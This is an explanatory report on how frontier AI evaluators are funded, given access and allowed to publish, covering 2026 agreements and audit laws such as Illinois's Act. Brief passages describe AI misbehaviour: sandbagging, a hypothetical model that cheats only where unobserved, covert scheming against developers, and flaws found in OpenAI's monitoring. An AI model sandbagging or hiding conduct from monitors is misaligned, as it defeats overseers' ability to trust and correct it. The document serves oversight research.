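Developers still do most of the testing they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. The developers ran 68% themselves, which leaves about 166 with some outside involvement. A few donors, companies and governments supply much of the money for the outside work, and some developers fund evaluators that help to evaluate them. The study covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other cases.

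| Source of money | Example | What a harsh report could cost the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Donations, with no fee for risk assessments | METR | Access to unreleased models, free computing and possibly some donors |
| Fees from the developer | Commercial testing firms | The next contract |
| Fees from a developer that is also a business partner | Accenture at Anthropic | The next contract and other shared business |
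| Government budget | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary access and political support |

METR refuses payment, so it has no fee to lose by being strict, but it could still lose its access to developers' models. It uses the free access and tokens (units of model use) from developers for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It could buy tokens for public models, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR acknowledged receiving non-public access and computing credits when it had no formal agreements guaranteeing access. A developer could therefore have withdrawn access without breaking a contract.

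METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Its record with Anthropic is somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic still gave METR staff access a few months after METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the company's argument inadequate. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic had already publicly promised to give evaluators access, so excluding its best-known critic would have been embarrassing.

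Donations can also run out. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a field that needs to grow, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

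A developer can influence an audit by choosing the auditor, no matter who pays. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He considers all four good choices. Goodfire sells tools for examining the inside of AI models and will use its own platform at OpenAI. This gives it a reason to find something that shows the platform works, as well as the usual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

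### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is the largest known test of developer-pays auditing in frontier AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), staff led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024, though this is a planned investment and not necessarily a fee to Accenture.

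Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to sell AI services to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A harsh report on Claude could make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services. Even a fixed, non-refundable audit fee wouldn't remove this conflict.

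Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic chose to fund the work directly because it was urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports this preference, and that no standards for such work existed yet. Pooled money would weaken Anthropic's control over the fee, but Accenture would still have Claude services to sell.

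The case for Accenture rests on its size. Even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue, and a scandal could harm its work for thousands of other clients. But the people who write the reports may depend on Anthropic far more than the parent company does, particularly if Faculty's managers are judged on the growth of this new business.

The agreement isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's statement that it will use other evaluators and that Accenture will work for other developers. A second evaluator examining the same systems could raise the chance of exposure, much as a backcheck does. In the example with Larch, raising that chance from 10% to above 30% would make honesty more profitable. Evaluators that examine different subjects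 would check each other much less.

### Two attempts to define independence

The members of the AI Evaluator Forum, chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, wrote their own voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and follows it, along with its own principles, in every model assessment to keep its work independent and transparent. It has also published reports separately from the developer, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

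SecureBio had four days to assess GPT-6 Astra, far less than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall, but OpenAI didn't have to provide more time. An evaluator that refuses short assessments may lose the job to one that accepts them, unless customers or regulators insist on the standard.

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI. The letter, as quoted by AFP, sets three minimum conditions:

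- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to meet the first condition. It seems to fail the second, because a joint business group with thousands of trained staff would normally count as significant. Whether it meets the third depends on how one reads "reward". A fixed fee doesn't depend on the findings, but the next contract might, and in the leniency model the next contract provides the whole reward. The letter's wording could cover renewal, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a developer dropped an evaluator because of its findings. A fixed term that the developer can't renew would be easier to check.

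Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own criteria, which rule out evaluators that own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Because these criteria focus on dependence, a very large firm can meet them more easily than a small one. The letter's second condition rules out any significant business relationship, even one that provides little of the evaluator's revenue.

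### Reputation, donors and friends

Defenders of paid auditing reply that an auditor's business depends on its credibility, so a firm caught lying for one client may lose the others. Suppose that, besides the $50 million penalty, exposure would cost Larch's auditor all its other clients, each worth $15 million in future profit. With a 10% chance of exposure, honesty is more profitable than leniency if the auditor has at least seven other clients. But the West has only about five leading frontier developers. An auditor that worked for all five would have four other clients to lose, so its expected loss from exposure would be $11 million, less than the $15 million it gains from leniency.

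The argument from reputation is therefore stronger for firms with many clients outside AI, but reputation can still fail to keep an auditor honest. In 2000, Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which was about $9 billion the following year. Andersen had far more to lose than Enron's fees, and it collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came out. But Enron was very valuable to the Houston partners who handled its account. When a specialist at Andersen objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

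It also matters who thinks well of the auditor. Factories in Gujarat could look for auditors known to be lenient, so the reputation that attracted clients could make the public trust an auditor less. If hospitals and regulators decided which AI auditors to recognize, auditors would have more reason to protect their credibility with those institutions.

An evaluator that takes no fees from developers can still depend on them in other ways. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR told AFP that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses direct payment, but not whether evaluators go easier on people they know. Frontier AI safety is a small field, and researchers move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work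 at OpenAI. Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at a developer, where the pay can be much higher.

Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however honest they try to be. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of this claim, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who works alongside a developer's staff for months may find it harder to report findings that hurt them.

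Donors can push in the opposite direction. A donor who gives because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one. If an alarming report made a $15 million grant 20 percentage points more likely, exaggeration would be worth $3 million on average to the evaluator. As with false reassurance, the exaggeration is unlikely to be exposed, because people can't conclude that a warning was exaggerated just because no catastrophe happened.

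METR's conclusions haven't all been alarming. It doubted that AI agents could hide a large rogue deployment, and it discounted the most dramatic productivity claims by Anthropic's employees. These judgments are some evidence against a bias towards alarm, but nobody can measure how far an evaluator leans either way, because there is no objective measurement of AI risk to compare its judgments with. Having evaluators with different kinds of funding examine the same model would at least show where they disagree.

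## Access to the developer's systems and the right to publish

Several evaluators can examine the same model only if its developer gives them access. Larch decides who may use Larch 3 before release, which records outsiders may read, how much time its engineers spend answering questions and, in many contracts, what the auditor may publish. Larch would still control these decisions if donors doubled METR's budget.

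Giving outside evaluators access takes work even when the developer is willing. Anthropic once said that collaborating with METR had required significant science and engineering support. In the discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone involved explained that Anthropic was overhauling the systems that ran its models, so keeping an unreleased model available to outsiders with proper access controls took a lot of effort. They added that the contact people at both organisations kept changing.

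### What each level of access can show

| What the auditor can reach | A claim it can check | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The product that customers use | "Larch 3 refuses dangerous virology requests" | How much virology the model knows |
| The unreleased model, without refusals and with its written reasoning | "Larch 3 can't help an untrained person make a virus" | How Larch trained the model |
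| Larch's full risk report and some of the evidence behind it | "Our evidence shows that the risk is low" | Whether Larch left evidence out |
| Training records and intermediate versions of the model | "We didn't train Larch 3 to hide what it is doing" | Whether staff follow the safety rules |
| Code, incident logs, internal messages and staff | "We keep our safety commitments" | Whatever Larch deliberately conceals |

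Testers without enough access can reach only tentative conclusions. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the Center said it could not reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own further training on it.

OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Some testers also got versions with fewer safeguards, and others could read the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reading the reasoning helped testers identify sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Testers can't tell from a score alone whether a model is sandbagging or can't do the task.

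Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers spent several weeks checking the method and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others. A review like this can expose a badly designed test, but the reviewers have to trust that the developer ran the test as described.

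Training records matter most when a model might behave well only during tests. A researcher at Apollo Research argues in *We need 3rd party training run assessments* that testing a finished model won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own. Suppose Larch 3 starts cheating on programming exercises halfway through training, and Larch penalizes every case it notices. The finished model may have stopped cheating, or it may cheat only where Larch doesn't look, and both versions could get the same test scores. With the training records, an auditor would at least know where to look. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

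An auditor has to see how Larch works day to day to find out whether it keeps its promises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October 2026 that outsiders running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That includes training code and the company's simulation tools.

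But wide access brings more material than a small team can read. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### A critical review and what followed

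METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an auditor can do with a developer's full argument and part of its evidence. For the first review, METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the report, an internal critique by one of Anthropic's teams, and data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its argument depended on. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers couldn't judge them. Anthropic revised its report several times during the review, and METR (2025) revised its review along with it.

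In March, METR (2026) made such changes visible by publishing separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

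The May review was harsher. It found that the evidence presented didn't adequately support Anthropic's "very low" rating of the risk from automated research. This doesn't mean that the risk was high.

Much of the evidence was also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used the model. METR saw some of this material through other projects with Anthropic but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

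METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and wrote a second review to cover the changes. But METR recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it and keeps the findings from before the revisions on record.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. A security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", with noticeably less conviction. If that is accurate, Anthropic had dropped its "very low" rating at some point after METR received the February report. METR's criticism is one plausible reason. Another is that the models had reached the top of the company's best tests, so those tests could no longer show that an ability was missing. METR could not make Anthropic change the rating, but it could publish its disagreement.

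### Who controls the report

Many evaluators have had much weaker rights. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI reviewed it and approved it in writing. The contracts defined OpenAI's confidential information to include its unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product and the contract's terms.

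If an auditor working for Larch under these terms found a dangerous flaw in the unreleased Larch 3, the finding would be Larch's secret, and the auditor couldn't reveal the clause that kept it secret. But one excerpt lifts the restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't restrict results from testing the public version. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and evaluators including METR, Apollo and Irregular published reports after such reviews.

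In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" that month.

In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact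 confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

At least one agreement that summer was stricter. After METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

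### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture on 18 September and one with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table gives the terms that the companies and the press have described.

| Evaluator and developer | Team and duration | Scope and access | Funding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; no end date reported | Risks, incidents and company practices; access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | METR's own funds | No veto on findings; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
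| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Team size not reported; investment planned over five years | Attacks on models, alignment tests and safeguards; details still under negotiation in October | Anthropic | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice; selected models, training records and staff | Not reported; OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
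| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Publication after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not reported; OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
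| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not reported; OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops and office space. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

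Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period limits the damage a careless newcomer could do, but it also gives the newcomer a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic until it can publish freely.

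When Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, it said evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", including watching models in training and speaking to staff, ITPro reported. Four weeks later, Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Accenture, which has at least $1 billion in planned investment from Anthropic and other business with it to protect, apparently had less access than METR, which takes no fee.

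Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of OpenAI's four. Apollo will test whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Its reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish something it learned in a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a Larch engineer told an auditor, under the same terms, that a team had switched off a monitor for a week. The auditor could look for the gap in the logs or ask Larch to confirm it. If the logs didn't establish it and Larch declined to confirm it, the auditor could report that Larch had declined and explain how this limited the conclusions,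 but couldn't publish what the engineer said.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its own researchers as the "primary audience". The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little they can use to check the company. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

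### Whether the companies kept their promises

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read staff's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Von Arx thinks employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

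Thezvi pointed out that no evaluator had the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator and kept the final say over much of what they could investigate.

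OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. But the Accord doesn't say how to conduct independent reviews, so it is much easier to meet than Altman's pledge.

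The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. But the agreements still offer more than most outside testers have had. Apollo's team will spend two person-years working at OpenAI, while the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. Narrow questions can also get clear answers, but the public may mistake four narrow studies for an audit of the whole company.

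Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to its promise, but Anthropic later redacted parts of METR's report on research speed, which shows that a right to publish conclusions doesn't guarantee readers the evidence. The six-person team is also small for its task. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that this comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expected the six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

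### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

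Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or putting anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

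OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, describes a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered. The company denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

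Without those details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR had proposed. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. Written rules on what staff may share would protect both OpenAI's secrets and its employees.

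### The threat of losing access

Developers can influence what evaluators publish without openly threatening them. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But Reuters reported that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

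Suppose an evaluator hopes to write eight reports on Larch, and a harsh first report would make Larch 40 percentage points more likely to end the relationship at the first opportunity. If Larch can end it at any time, seven future reports are at risk, and the evaluator loses an average of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 reports by being harsh. If the contract guarantees the first four reports, only the last four are at risk, and the average loss falls to 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

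The protection weakens as renewal approaches. By the fourth report, the evaluator has as much to lose as it would without a guarantee. A non-renewable term would remove the threat completely, but Larch would then have to admit a new team that didn't know its systems.

Making refusals public also weakens a developer's threat to shut an evaluator out, because it makes the threat more expensive to carry out. Suppose Larch expects the next harsh report to cost it $6 million in business. Excluding the evaluator quietly would save that money. But if customers would hear about the exclusion and take $10 million of business elsewhere, Larch does better by letting the evaluator stay. As with unraveling, the pressure depends on customers knowing about the refusal.

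Developers can also obstruct an audit without refusing any request. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The public account doesn't show that OpenAI delayed on purpose, and the researchers praised the access they eventually got. A contract could still set deadlines for handing over records and let the auditor publish a list of what it requested and when each item arrived. METR's October proposal covers some of this by calling for private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

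A simple rule could replace some of the bargaining. The participant who described METR's early work with Anthropic proposed that whenever at least ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. METR could then examine the model during internal use, before the pressure of a launch. But neither a rule nor a fixed term at one company would have removed the worry METR and Redwood described, which was about how developers in general would respond to later incidents.

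### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. An evaluator who learns how Larch trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, even unintentionally, and a thief might find the evaluator's computers easier to break into than Larch's. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

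Protecting confidential information takes up evaluators' time and limits useful discussion. METR gives each unreleased model a codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. For every evaluation, it also makes a secret copy of its software that only the people on that project can open, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This prevents other colleagues from pointing out mistakes in the work.

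The measures that developers discussed with evaluators in October would have greater drawbacks. One was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work, which could discourage staff from speaking frankly. Another was to stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, separate teams of six at four developers would take 24 of METR's 25 technical staff, leaving almost nobody to do research or compare the teams' findings.

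Secure evaluation replaces some of this trust with encryption and specialised hardware. To test Larch 3 on two hundred secret virology questions, Larch and its auditor could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions and score the answers, and both inspect its code.
2. They run the program on a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. The processor issues a signed fingerprint that identifies the program.
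3. Larch checks the fingerprint, then sends the key to its encrypted model weights. The auditor does the same for its encrypted questions.
4. The program releases only what they agreed on, such as a total score, and erases the rest.

The auditor never holds the weights, and Larch never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse those questions on Larch 4. But both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have broken protections of this kind before. Larch could also supply a more cautious model than the one it sells. To rule that out, the auditor would need a fingerprint of the weights under test and proof that Larch runs the same weights for its customers.

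The method works best for fixed sets of questions. It is less suited to testing a model's safeguards, because the tester has to read each answer before choosing the next attack, and it can't be used to interview engineers. Simpler arrangements protect only one side or rely on promises. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", a commitment not to store their queries, but the evaluators have to trust OpenAI to keep it. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. This protected OpenAI's secrets but did not keep the evaluators' methods hidden from OpenAI.

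### Research without a contract

Researchers who have not signed a contract with the developer can publish what they like, but their testing may break its terms of service. These terms commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to make. The developer can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking.

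In a 2024 paper, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbors for such work. The legal safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbor protects their accounts from suspension. A researcher may need both, since a promise not to sue doesn't stop the developer from cutting off access to the model.

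Researchers are hard to tell from attackers because both may send the same dangerous request. If Larch alone decides who counts as a researcher, it can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers, or giving people an independent review when a developer suspends them.

Governments can partly protect researchers. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover research on harms other than security flaws, such as biased medical advice.

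A safe harbor also gives researchers no access beyond what the public has. A university team could show that Larch 3's refusals fail and publish the result without asking Larch, but it couldn't test a model that Larch uses only internally or read Larch's training records.

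## Audits required by law

Under a safe harbor, Larch can still keep outsiders away from its internal models and training records, but a law can require it to let them in. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, and European rules called for outside testing of the most advanced models, with exceptions.

A mandate guarantees auditors some customers, so they can train staff before winning a contract. If the law requires the audit before release, every rival waits as long as Larch does, and in the earlier example that equal delay was enough to make the three-week audit worthwhile. If the law also requires publication, a developer can't withhold a bad result and pass for one that nobody has examined.

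But Larch can still decide how good an audit to buy. Suppose the law accepts both a $500,000 audit, in which the auditor only reads Larch's policies, and a $3 million audit, in which the auditor also checks whether staff follow them. If both end in the same statement of compliance, Larch and its rivals each save $2.5 million by choosing the cheaper one. Every developer would then have an audit that reveals little. Larch's auditors would also still depend on Larch to rehire them.

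### The rules in December 2026

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audit requirement starts a year later.

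As of 29 November, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), but the proposed FRONTIER Act would limit the auditing requirements states can impose.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. The article doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. That expectation comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance by other means.

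New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect in January 2027, does not require audits. The bill originally did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the legislature dropped the requirement before the final version. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for outside audits, but in November CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* still described it as voluntary and nonbinding.

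| | Illinois Act | EU AI Act and Code | New York RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding; audits start in 2028 | Act binding; Code voluntary | Binding from January 2027 | None |
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with the most advanced models | Same thresholds as Illinois | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
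| Outside check | Yearly audit of the company | Tests of each new model, with two exemptions | None | Assessment by an auditor or evaluator, at no set interval |
| Standard | The Act and the developer's own safety framework | State-of-the-art tests for severe risks | None | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| What the public gets | Summary and redacted report | Summaries when needed | A statement of how far outside evaluators took part | Not specified |
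| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for going without an audit | None |

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to an incident, such as a biological attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. An auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test any models.

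An audit's usefulness therefore depends largely on what the developer promised. Suppose Larch's framework commits it to running two hundred virology questions on every new model and delaying release if the model matches working virologists. An auditor can check whether Larch ran the test and acted on the result. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", almost anything Larch does will comply. Larch can also be penalized for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. But a developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, so the public can at least see when it weakens a promise.

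The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the results, and neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that term. Accenture could probably audit Anthropic if the term means only owning shares, but probably couldn't if it also includes a joint business that sells Anthropic's models.

The Act also doesn't limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, and it doesn't provide for backchecks. Gujarat's old system had such a limit, but that alone didn't keep auditors honest. Illinois does require the report to name the audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and the information reviewed, which is more than most published AI evaluations include.

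The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what Larch publishes. Larch may require the auditor to read them at Larch's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larch must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it removed and why.

The state's attorney general, who enforces the Act, also gets a redacted copy. Illinois has therefore not solved the problem Liam Byrne raised about METR's report on Anthropic, that a company can have good reason to keep evidence from its rivals even when an official needs it. The attorney general could perhaps get the full text through a lawsuit, but would have to decide whether to sue before reading it.

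The penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose the audit costs Larch $2 million a year and earns it nothing. Refusing for three years would cost up to $1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million, slightly more than the $6 million cost of complying. If a thorough audit cost $3 million a year, or $9 million in total, refusing would be cheaper. A court could treat the missing report as a further violation, and customers would notice, so an open refusal seems unlikely. The more likely problem is that Larch buys an audit just good enough to avoid a penalty.

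European fines could be far larger. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $600 million.

### When Europe expects outside testing

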